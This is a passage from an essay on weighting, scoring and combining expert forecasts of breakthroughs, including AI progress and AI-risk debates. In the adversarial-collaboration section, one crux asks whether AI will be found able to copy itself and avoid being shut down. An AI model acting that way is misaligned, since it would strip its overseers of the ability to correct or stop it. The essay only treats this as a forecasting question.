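$$w = \begin{cases} C \times K & \text{if } C \ge \alpha \\ 0 & \text{if } C < \alpha \end{cases}$$

Take three invented experts, ten seed questions and a cutoff of 0.05:

| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Final weight |
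|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 63% |
| Finn | 0, 5, 3, 2 | 0.24 | 1.0 | 0.24 | 37% |
| Emil | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.6 | 0.003 | 0% |

Emil gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true answers fell outside them, when only one should have. Even without a cutoff, he would get less than half a percent of the weight. Calibration scores can differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, while halving the width of every range adds at most about 0.6 to the information score. Narrow ranges therefore help an expert only against others who are about equally well calibrated.

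Suppose Dora gives a conjecture a 20% chance of being proved within ten years, Finn gives it 40% and Emil 90%. The linear pool is 50% with equal weights and 27% with Cooke's weights.

Without the cutoff, experts might get a better long-run score by misstating their beliefs. The theory doesn't determine how high the cutoff should be, so the analyst picks the level at which the combined forecast scores best on the seed questions. This often excludes experts with decent scores, because others already contribute the same information.

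### Does skill on seed questions carry over?

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 on subjects such as volcanoes, ice sheets and invasive carp. Weighting experts by performance did better than weighting them equally in all but one study. But this test favored performance weights, because it used the same seed questions to set the weights and to grade the forecasts. For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the questions, graded the forecasts on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights then did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of such a result would be about 0.001.

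The weighted forecasts scored better overall because they were about twice as informative, although their calibration score was only about three quarters of the equal-weight score. An engineer choosing between designs may accept that tradeoff, but someone worried about being unprepared for an early breakthrough might prefer the vaguer equal-weight forecast. In a study of surgical procedures, however, weighting cut the combined score by more than half.

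Earlier tests were less favourable to performance weights. Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time, weighted the experts by their answers to the others and used those weights to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the test to 40.

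Cooke objects that leaving out one question at a time is biased against his method. Suppose one expert says a coin lands heads 80% of the time, another says 20%, and the coin has landed heads in five of ten tosses. The experts deserve equal weight, so the combined forecast is 50%. If one of the tails is left out, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight. The combined forecast then gives only a 32% chance of tails, the result it is being tested on. Leaving out a head creates the same bias against heads. The objection is a good one, although it comes from the method's inventor. Colson and Cooke also count 45 wins for performance weights in 62 mostly older studies that Justin Eggstaff and colleagues had analysed using many different splits.

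All of these tests show only that skill on some seed questions carries over to other seed questions, because analysts can rarely check the quantities that the experts were hired to estimate. Assuming that the skill also carries over to the target is a much safer inference when the target is another measurement in the same field than when it is a breakthrough. A number theorist may be very good at estimating how many papers on prime numbers will appear next year, because that number changes slowly, but have no special insight into when someone will find the missing idea for a proof.

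I would therefore expect seed questions to be more useful for spotting overconfident experts than for finding the person who knows the date.

 

Many forecasters are overconfident. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. You can sometimes see overconfidence in the answers before the outcome is known. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people about AI's abilities in 2027, such as the share of human entrants it would beat in a programming contest, and had them give ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. The ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right.

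### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Short-term questions about AI are closer to the subject than most seed questions. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts about threats to humanity, with some questions due within a few years and others running to 2100. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what AI actually achieved:

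| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast progress would be, and the superforecasters were further off every time. The Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, surprised both groups most.

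Both groups underestimated progress on AI but overestimated it on climate technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

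Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and a prediction of no change is hard to beat on those.

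An average score over such questions can hide the skill that matters for forecasting breakthroughs. If one of twenty unlikely events happens, a forecaster who gave each event a 2% chance gets an average Brier score of 0.048. A forecaster who gave each 10% gets 0.050, which is slightly worse, despite having given the event that happened five times the probability.

The tournament's organisers found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. They had hoped to use that accuracy to decide whose views on the distant future to believe, but the most accurate forecasters don't share a long-run view that others could adopt.

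### AI forecasts since 2025

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' AI predictions with about 18 months of results. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what company leaders promised in six months took six to eighteen months.

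Some of his evidence comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In the spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5, but Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

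Todd's ranking is useful but informal. Company leaders mostly made their predictions in interviews and essays, without probabilities, so nobody can compare them with the others by Brier score. Someone also has to decide which of their many statements to count.

Forecasts over shorter periods also look better than his title suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median was 60% and AI reached 72.6%. The one large miss was on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

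Forecasters within each group also disagree widely. LEAP's median forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, were low, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the test's hard problems by 2030. The institute plans to find out which panelists were most accurate on questions like this and what those panelists believe about other topics. That seems more promising than trusting or distrusting superforecasters as a class.

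### A few questions from one fast period

The four AI outcomes in the persuasion tournament look like strong evidence for the experts. If they were independent, one could multiply the ratios of the two groups' probabilities:

$$\frac{21.4}{9.3} \times \frac{25}{7.2} \times \frac{43.5}{20.1} \times \frac{8.6}{2.3} \approx 65$$

The results would then favour the experts' way of forecasting AI by 65 to 1. But the same improvement in language models was behind all four results. If that one surprise explains them all, the four questions count as one, and the ratio is between 2 and 4.

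Most of the forecasts that Todd examined don't show whether a forecaster had insight or just a habit of expecting everything soon. He explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration in AI progress would last or fade, and that he often placed his forecasts halfway between the two. The acceleration lasted, so anyone who had bet on it, for either reason, did well on mathematics, programming and revenue at once. The same habit would have produced dreadful forecasts in the 1960s.

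Moving all the superforecasters' dates earlier because their past forecasts were too late would also be a mistake. In spring 2026, their median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2028, while the experts said 2030. The superforecasters may have already adjusted, in which case a second adjustment would overshoot.

AI systems can now be tested on far more questions than any human can. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, 17 systems ranked above superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard of questions drawn from datasets. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that many questions concern weather, sports and finance, where access to data helps more than judgment. The objection is fair,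 though the company has an interest in making it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI forecasters match the best humans on traditional questions and asks how quickly their advantage shrinks on unusual ones. A large record on ordinary questions would measure an AI's calibration very precisely but would not test whether that calibration holds for breakthroughs.

### Reciprocal scoring

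Some methods score forecasts without using the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide skilled forecasters into two teams that cannot communicate, ask each person to predict the other team's median, and award larger prizes for closer predictions. The organisers can therefore pay out on a question about the year 2100 as soon as both teams have answered.

This can reward honesty because each forecaster expects the other team to be competent and to be looking for the truth. The best guess at what they will find is then the forecaster's own best estimate. In a simplified version of the model that Karger and colleagues use, someone who cares about the truth with strength *a* and about the prize with strength *b* does best by reporting

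$$f = \frac{a\,E[\theta] + b\,E[m]}{a+b}$$

where *θ* is the true value, *m* is what the others will say on average, and *E* stands for the forecaster's expectation. If each person has one piece of unbiased evidence and no other information, the two expectations are the same and the honest answer wins.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 with questions about topics such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices, all of which would resolve at the end of the month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another could win prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and the third entered a random draw. Median scores, where lower is better, were −0.53 for accuracy prizes, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the draw. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than accuracy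 prizes on a second measure that used people's whole ranges. The superforecasters scored −0.87 on the main measure, better than all three groups.

In a second study, in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid under various policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly for 2020, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for deaths that year was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

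The teams earned money for agreeing, whether or not they were right. If everyone's evidence contains the same error *d*, the forecasts will centre on *θ* + *d*, the two teams will agree, and the error will not show up in any score. Teams forecasting a breakthrough would read the same papers and surveys, so a shared error is likely.

Forecasters could also settle on a lazy answer. If they all expect each other to copy the first number in a web search, each does best by copying it. Karger and colleagues think that reputable forecasters, large prizes and knowing that somebody on the other side is working hard can prevent this. In an anonymous survey after the Covid study, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and the other 7 said they sometimes had not.

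Private knowledge is harder to deal with. Suppose an engineer has seen an unreleased AI system almost prove a conjecture and believes there is an 80% chance of a proof this year. If she is scored against the other team's median and expects it to be 20%, she expects a squared error of 0.36 for answering honestly and zero for answering 20%, as if she knew nothing. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams, since if each of fifty people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. This works when the fact is in an obscure foreign-language article, but not when it is a company secret.

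### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec, a psychologist at MIT, proposed a rule in 2004 that can reward people for what others don't know. Respondents choose an answer and also predict what share of the group will choose each one. If *xₖ* is the share who choose answer *k*, *ȳₖ* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that share, and *yⱼ* are the respondent's own predictions, someone who chooses *k* scores

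$$\ln \frac{x_k}{\bar y_k} + \sum_j x_j \ln \frac{y_j}{x_j}$$

The first term is positive if the chosen answer is more common than the group predicted. The second term is at most zero, and it equals zero when the respondent predicts the shares exactly.

An example shows why honest answers have higher expected scores. Suppose everyone in a field thinks the share of colleagues who expect a proof within ten years is either 30% or 60%, with even odds. A researcher who expects a proof treats her own opinion as a small piece of evidence for 60%. By Bayes' rule, she raises the probability of 60% to two thirds, so she expects 50% of the field to agree with her. A colleague who doesn't expect a proof predicts that only 41% will say yes. The first researcher therefore thinks "yes" is probably more popular than the field will predict. Her expected score from the first term is 0.05 if she says yes and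 −0.12 if she lies. The doubter's expected score is 0.03 for the honest answer and −0.14 for the lie.

According to *Collective Revelation*, results of this type assume that people's beliefs come from independent random events whose distribution everybody knows. AI experts don't fit this description very well. Karger and colleagues cite an experiment in which the method made answers to online surveys more honest, but more honest answers aren't necessarily more accurate.

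The engineer with the secret does much better under this method than under reciprocal scoring, which would give insiders a reason to withhold what they know. Suppose 20% of respondents have seen the unreleased system. They answer "yes" and correctly predict that 20% of all respondents will do the same. The other 80% answer "no" and predict that 5% will say "yes". The geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" is 6.6%, so the score for "yes" is ln(0.20/0.066), or about 1.1, while the score for "no" is −0.14.

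But the insiders would receive the same score of 1.1 if they had watched a misleading demonstration and the proof contained a gap that couldn't be fixed. They would still know that outsiders hadn't seen the demonstration, so they would still correctly predict the share of people giving each answer. The rule rewards an opinion for being more common than expected, which can happen because the people who hold it have inside knowledge or because they share a mistake.

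### Enthusiasts and insiders

Sceptics are unlikely to make a career of either carbon capture or AI, so it is not surprising that the carbon capture experts' forecasts were too high. But the AI experts' forecasts were too low, even though their field also tends to attract enthusiasts. An analyst who automatically discounted enthusiasts' forecasts would have improved the carbon capture forecasts but made the AI forecasts worse.

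Financial interests also make it harder to decide whose forecast to trust. In LEAP's early results, the Forecasting Research Institute found industry leaders far more optimistic than other experts and the public. A company raising billions of dollars benefits if investors think the breakthrough is close. Some sceptics have interests too, such as a professor whose own approach will look obsolete if the rival one succeeds.

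Yet leaders also know things that others don't. The best public score on FrontierMath was 2% until December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. People inside the company knew the higher score before outside forecasters could use it. Leaders can also help make their own predictions come true by deciding how much computing power to devote to a problem.

It is hard to tell what company leaders know from what they want investors to believe, but the time scale of the forecast helps. Inside knowledge of an unreleased model helps a lot in forecasting the next several months, because outsiders will soon see that model's results. It helps much less with a date fifteen years away, which depends on ideas that nobody inside or outside the company has had yet, and leaders have just as strong an incentive to sound optimistic about that date.

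## Representing and explaining disagreement

Testing experts and allowing for their interests may rule out some forecasts, but the rest can still be decades apart. Averaging them gives a single date but doesn't show whether anyone agrees with it. Adamczewski found that answers in the 2023 survey about the probability of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2080 or 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%, so the mean lies between the clusters, where few people answered.

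The wording of the questions may explain part of this split, since respondents asked for dates expected full automation of labor (FAOL) much sooner than those asked for probabilities. But the same two wordings did not produce as strong a split for high-level machine intelligence, so some of the disagreement about FAOL is probably real.

### Uncertainty within experts and disagreement between them

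A combined forecast can be vague because each expert is unsure or because the experts disagree. Analysts can separate the two with the law of total variance. If *n* experts give an event the probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, with an average of $\bar p$, then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The left side is the total variance. On the right, the first sum is the average uncertainty within experts, and the second is the disagreement between them. For two experts who say 20% and 80%, the average is 50%, so the total is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each expert's own variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and each forecast is 0.3 from the average, which adds 0.3² = 0.09.

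| Two experts' forecasts | Average | Total variance | Within experts | Between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 20% and 80% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0% and 100% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Every row has the same average, but an official should respond to the rows differently. Two experts who both say 50% may have little to learn from each other, so a better forecast will have to come from new evidence. If one says 0% and the other says 100%, one of them is badly wrong, and it makes sense to ask both for their reasons before paying for more research.

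The same method works for dates. Experts A and B, who earlier gave hazard rates of 10% and 1% a year for the proof of a conjecture, have mean waits of 10 and 100 years. With a constant hazard rate the standard deviation equals the mean, so the variance within experts is (10² + 100²)/2 = 5,050. The variance between them is 45² = 2,025. Disagreement makes up only 29% of the total variance, even though their median dates are 62 years apart, because B is so unsure. If either expert thought the proof might never come, there would be no mean date, and the analyst would have to go back to probabilities for particular years.

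On questions where members of the expert panel LEAP could give a range, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in forecasts to individual experts' uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. The share due to disagreement is 47% for forecasts of self-driving taxi trips and 59% for forecasts of how much AI-discovered drugs will earn by 2030. Among members of the public, it is 63% across all questions.

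The experts' professions explain little of their disagreement. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. They found statistically significant differences in 32 of them, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. An economist who expects fast progress therefore disagrees with other economists about as much as with computer scientists.

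The 51% is probably too high, though, because the calculation uses the experts' stated ranges, and experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Wider ranges would increase the share of uncertainty that comes from each expert's own forecast without changing how far apart their central estimates are.

That share also isn't directly comparable with results for yes-or-no questions. LEAP's experts gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter said at least 81%, and a quarter said 30% or less. Even with a split this wide, disagreement among four experts at 30%, 60%, 60% and 81% would account for only about 14% of the total variance, because a probability near 50% already contains so much uncertainty.

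### Showing the disagreement

Adamczewski recommends surrounding the survey's central curve with a shaded band that contains the middle half of the respondents' curves. His confidence in this change was "very high", though he was only moderately confident in some of his others. In his combined forecast of automation by 2103, the band runs from 25% to 100%, so an official can see immediately that the experts disagree. But the official can't use the band to calculate an expected cost or to tell whether opinions are spread evenly across it or bunched at its ends. People may also mistake it for a confidence interval, but it only shows where the middle half of the experts' opinions lie, and the truth could easily be outside it.

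A mixture, such as the linear pool, keeps the bunching visible. For the two experts who expected a breakthrough in 2030 and 2090, each give or take three years, it has a peak around each date, and an official can use it to calculate expected costs. Reporting only its median would be a mistake, because the median is 2036 with 51% of the weight on the earlier expert and 2084 with 49%.

A third possibility, called imprecise probability, is to keep a set of distributions without choosing among them. Expert A gives the conjecture a 63% chance of being proved within ten years and B gives it 10%, so the analyst reports a range of 10% to 63%.

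Suppose a bank uses an encryption method that a proof would break. Replacing the method now would cost $20 million, and a proof within ten years would cost the bank $100 million if it were still using the method. Depending on the distribution, the bank's expected loss from waiting is between $10 million and $63 million. If replacement cost $5 million, every distribution in the set would favor it, and if it cost $70 million, none would. At $20 million, the better choice depends on which expert is right, so the bank needs a further rule. It could choose the option with the smaller worst-case expected loss, which is replacement, at $20 million rather than $63 million. But the bank would then be considering only the most alarming expert's forecast, however weak that expert's reasons are.

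Sets of distributions can also respond slowly to evidence. Suppose the set includes every possible weighting of A and B, and ten years pass without a proof. A still gives 63% for the next ten years and B still gives 10%, so the range is as wide as before. An equal-weight pool would have moved towards B. An analyst can avoid this problem by excluding extreme weights from the start, but then has to decide which weights are extreme.

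The last option is to publish separate forecasts and label each with the theory behind it. Sarma and colleagues prefer this to averaging and divide AI forecasters into three camps. Scaling maximalists think larger versions of current systems can produce AGI, perhaps by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Paradigm shift advocates think deep learning needs new ideas, and their dates run from the 2030s to the 2050s or later. Economic sceptics may expect AGI soon, but they think it will change the economy slowly and not transform it until the 2040s or later.

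An official can use labels like these to decide what to look out for. If larger models stop getting better at unfamiliar problems, for example, the scaling maximalists' date should become less credible. But the economic sceptics are answering a different question, about what happens after AGI arrives, and one person can be both a scaling maximalist and an economic sceptic. Giving the three camps weights that add up to 100% and averaging their dates would therefore be a mistake.

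### The case against pooling

David Keith, who studies climate and energy policy, argued in *When Is It Appropriate to Combine Expert Judgments?* (1996) that analysts should rarely pool experts who hold incompatible models. His main reason was that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. Suppose nine of ten invited experts hold A's theory and one holds B's. The linear pool gives a 58% chance of a proof within ten years. If nine held B's theory and one held A's, the pool would give 15% for the same conjecture.

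In *Use (and Abuse) of Expert Elicitation in Support of Decision Making for Public Policy* (2014), Granger Morgan recommended running the whole policy analysis separately with each expert's judgments. If every version leads to the same choice, there is no need to combine them. Otherwise, the decision-maker ought to know that the experts' judgments lead to different choices, which an average would conceal. Morgan and Keith had faced this problem when they interviewed 16 climate scientists about how much the earth would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. One scientist expected much less warming than the others and was very sure of it. Including that answer in an average would have lowered the estimate a little and concealed that one scientist had a different theory of the climate.

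The usual reply is that a decision needs some weighting. The bank will either replace its encryption or not. If *w* is the probability that A's theory is right, replacement is worth the money when

$$0.63\,w + 0.10\,(1-w) > 0.20$$

which means when *w* is more than roughly one in five. A bank that pays is acting as though A has at least that much chance of being right, whether or not anyone has written the number down.

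This reply is correct, but it doesn't justify counting experts. Keith and Morgan are right that the analyst should first work out what each theory implies. The analyst can then tell the bank the weight at which its decision would change. It is much easier to judge whether A's theory has at least a one-in-five chance of being right than to agree on its exact probability. When someone needs a single number, the analyst should assign weights to the theories, regardless of how many experts hold each.

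### What makes a good crux

Separate forecasts are more useful if the forecasters can say what would change their minds. A crux is a question whose answer would bring two disagreeing forecasters closer together. Suppose A and B consider whether anyone will prove a simpler version of the conjecture by the end of 2029:

| | Expert A | Expert B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a proof of the simpler version by 2029 | 70% | 10% | |
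| Chance of a full proof within ten years, given that simpler proof | 75% | 55% | 20 points |
| Chance of a full proof within ten years, without it | 35% | 5% | 30 points |
| Overall chance of a full proof within ten years | 63% | 10% | 53 points |

The answer will narrow the gap either way. To calculate by how much on average, let $\bar c$ be the average of their probabilities for the crux, *a₁* and *b₁* their forecasts if the answer is yes, and *a₀* and *b₀* their forecasts if it is no. The expected gap is

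$$\bar c\,|a_1 - b_1| + (1-\bar c)\,|a_0 - b_0| = 0.4 \times 20 + 0.6 \times 30 = 26 \text{ points}$$

So the crux should close 27 of the 53 points, or about half.

For its own study of cruxes, the Forecasting Research Institute, in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, calls a measure of this kind the value of discrimination, although it uses a logarithmic scale instead of percentage points. It also calculates the value of information, which is how much one person expects to learn from the answer. If *u* is the person's present forecast, *c* the probability of a yes, and *u₁* and *u₀* the forecasts after a yes and a no, then

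$$\text{VOI} = H(u) - \big[c\,H(u_1) + (1-c)\,H(u_0)\big]$$

$$H(x) = -x\log x - (1-x)\log(1-x)$$

The function *H* measures uncertainty, which is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Dividing the result by *H(u)* gives the share of the person's uncertainty that the answer should remove, which is 11% for A and 24% for B.

A question about an alarming event can be useless as a crux if the event wouldn't change a forecaster's view. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data, a sceptic with the alias Eve gave a 15% chance that AI would be behind major cyberattacks by 2030 and that a breach would kill or injure at least a hundred people. The question had zero value for her because such attacks would not have changed her 3% estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe.

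People with extreme forecasts also can't expect to change their minds much. Someone who gives an event a 0.1% chance would contradict themselves by thinking they are more than 10% likely to raise that to 1% soon, because a 10% chance of believing 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why and to agree on what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in April and May 2023 with 22 people. Eleven of them, including nine superforecasters, were sceptical about the risk from AI. The other eleven, mostly AI safety researchers, were concerned about it. Both groups forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

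Over eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and held video calls that each paired a sceptic with a concerned participant. On the calls, each summarised the other's view and both tried to think of cruxes that would resolve by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The forecasts barely moved. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited how governments and the public had begun responding to AI that spring, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, because each side could summarise the other's case well.

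The short-term cruxes also explained little of the disagreement. The institute expected one of the best to close 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or about 5%. One of the stronger questions was whether METR, or a similar group, would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. If it happened, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, still far below the concerned group's figure.

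Some popular topics were almost useless as cruxes. Whether American economic growth would average 4% a year until 2030 had no value as a crux to the median member of either group. Sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving new mathematical problems by 2030, higher than the concerned group's 10%, but the answer would hardly have changed anyone's view of the risk. The mathematical breakthroughs of autumn 2026 would probably not have resolved much of their disagreement, then.

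Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. But when the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups disagreed far more about when this consequence of the breakthrough would follow than about whether the breakthrough would come this century. The sceptics' views on catastrophe were therefore a poor guide to their views on AI progress.

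The institute traced some of the gap to broader differences in outlook. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants thought about what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. One reader of the institute's summary offered a less psychological explanation, which was that anyone who predicts a departure from history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the record. Another reader replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. Both points seem right, but a forecaster can't use either to determine how much to trust a particular argument.

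Another result is a problem for anyone who wants independent forecasts. One of the best cruxes for each group was whether people they respected would change their minds. The median sceptic would forecast 1% if superforecasters as a group changed their views and 0.02% if they didn't. Participants may have sensibly reasoned that their peers would change their minds only in response to important new evidence. But if many forecasters are waiting for one another to update, they may all update late.

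The exact percentages are weak evidence because the study had eleven people on each side, all picked because they disagreed. The researchers have since published it in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). The institute suggests that large disagreements probably have no single strong crux, since people who had one would already disagree less. But A and B disagree by 53 points, and settling one question would close about half of that gap because they disagree so strongly about its answer.

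### Conditional trees

A single crux does not show how one development leads to another. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to connect several questions in a simplified Bayesian network, a diagram that shows how the probability of each event depends on others. A tree begins with a near-term question, and each answer leads to later questions and eventually to the one the forecasters care about.

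The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters. Its final question was whether AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100. Forecasters judged the trees' questions that resolved by 2030 to be, on average, about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. This comparison depends on what forecasters say they would believe after each answer, and they may react differently once the answers are known. One of the most informative questions was whether revenue from deep learning would double every two years from 2023 to 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has since opened the final question and the four best indicators to the public.

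Trees can also show which part of a model two people disagree about. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking another forecaster's structure and filling in one's own probabilities. Suppose B borrows A's forecasts for the full proof (75% with the simpler proof and 35% without it), but still gives the simpler proof a 10% chance. B's overall forecast becomes 0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 35% = 39%. Of the 53 points between them, 24 come from disagreement about whether the simpler proof will be found, and 29 from disagreement about how likely the full proof is with or without it.

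The split depends slightly on which of B's forecasts A adopts first. If A starts with B's forecasts for the full proof, A's overall forecast falls from 63% to 40%, and disagreement about the simpler proof accounts for the other 30 points. That disagreement makes up about half of the gap in either order. The two experts can therefore expect to learn something by 2029, but they should also start discussing why A thinks a full proof is fairly likely even if the simpler one isn't found.

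### When would AI speed up AI research?

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions on a subject closer to a research breakthrough. They asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. They measured progress by effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If developers use twice as much computing power and their new methods need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

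The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5. Supposing that AI could succeed at day-long research tasks made little difference, because many forecasters already expected that by 2027.

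METR concluded that observing AI's performance on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement. But the numbers support this only if AI passes the test. An expert and a superforecaster whose views match the medians might give AI a 50% and a 20% chance of passing, respectively. To be consistent, the expert must then give a 19.5% chance of threefold acceleration if AI fails, and the superforecaster 5.5%. A failure would therefore widen the gap between them from 12 points to 14. The expected gap across both outcomes is about 10 points, only slightly less than the original. This is only an illustration, because medians from different questions don't describe a real person, but it shows why the calculation has to include both outcomes.

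The groups disagreed much more about what would follow. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy consumption in one year. The median expert gave each a probability of more than 18%, and the median superforecaster less than 0.5%. Both groups raised their forecasts when they assumed threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but this didn't close the gap. One reason was that experts generally took threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split on that. In the pilot, as in the adversarial collaboration, people could come fairly close on a technical development and remain far apart on its effects.

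### Agreement on definitions and data

Sarma and colleagues, reviewing AGI forecasts for RAND, concluded that differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. People with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often forecast very different dates. The review did not test this experimentally, but the adversarial collaboration supports it. Its participants used one definition of catastrophe, shared their reading and talked for eight weeks, but the gap between their forecasts remained.

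*Why They Disagree*, an analysis of podcast debates, divides the premises behind opinions on AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Experts can settle definitional premises by agreeing on a definition, and many factual ones by sharing data. But the date of a breakthrough also depends on causal premises, such as whether more computing power will produce the missing abilities. Past data may fit several of these equally well, so experts who share the data can still disagree about the date.

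RAND's review names three main disagreements: whether scaling up current methods will lead to AGI, how quickly AI would spread through the economy, and how fast it would improve after reaching human level. Only the question about scaling directly affects when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues expect the best evidence on it to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. To settle the question, those runs would have to show whether the models do better on problems unlike any they have seen, since both sides already expect further gains on familiar tests.

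"Will scaling be enough?" is the kind of disagreement called a crux, but it has no resolution date and wouldn't pass the clairvoyance test, because even someone who could see the future would have to ask what "enough" means. Somebody has to choose unfamiliar problems to test the model on, set a passing score, and ask both sides what they would forecast after each possible result. This is worth doing before the expensive training run, because afterwards each side can easily explain why it expected the outcome.

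### Is a proof of P ≠ NP near?

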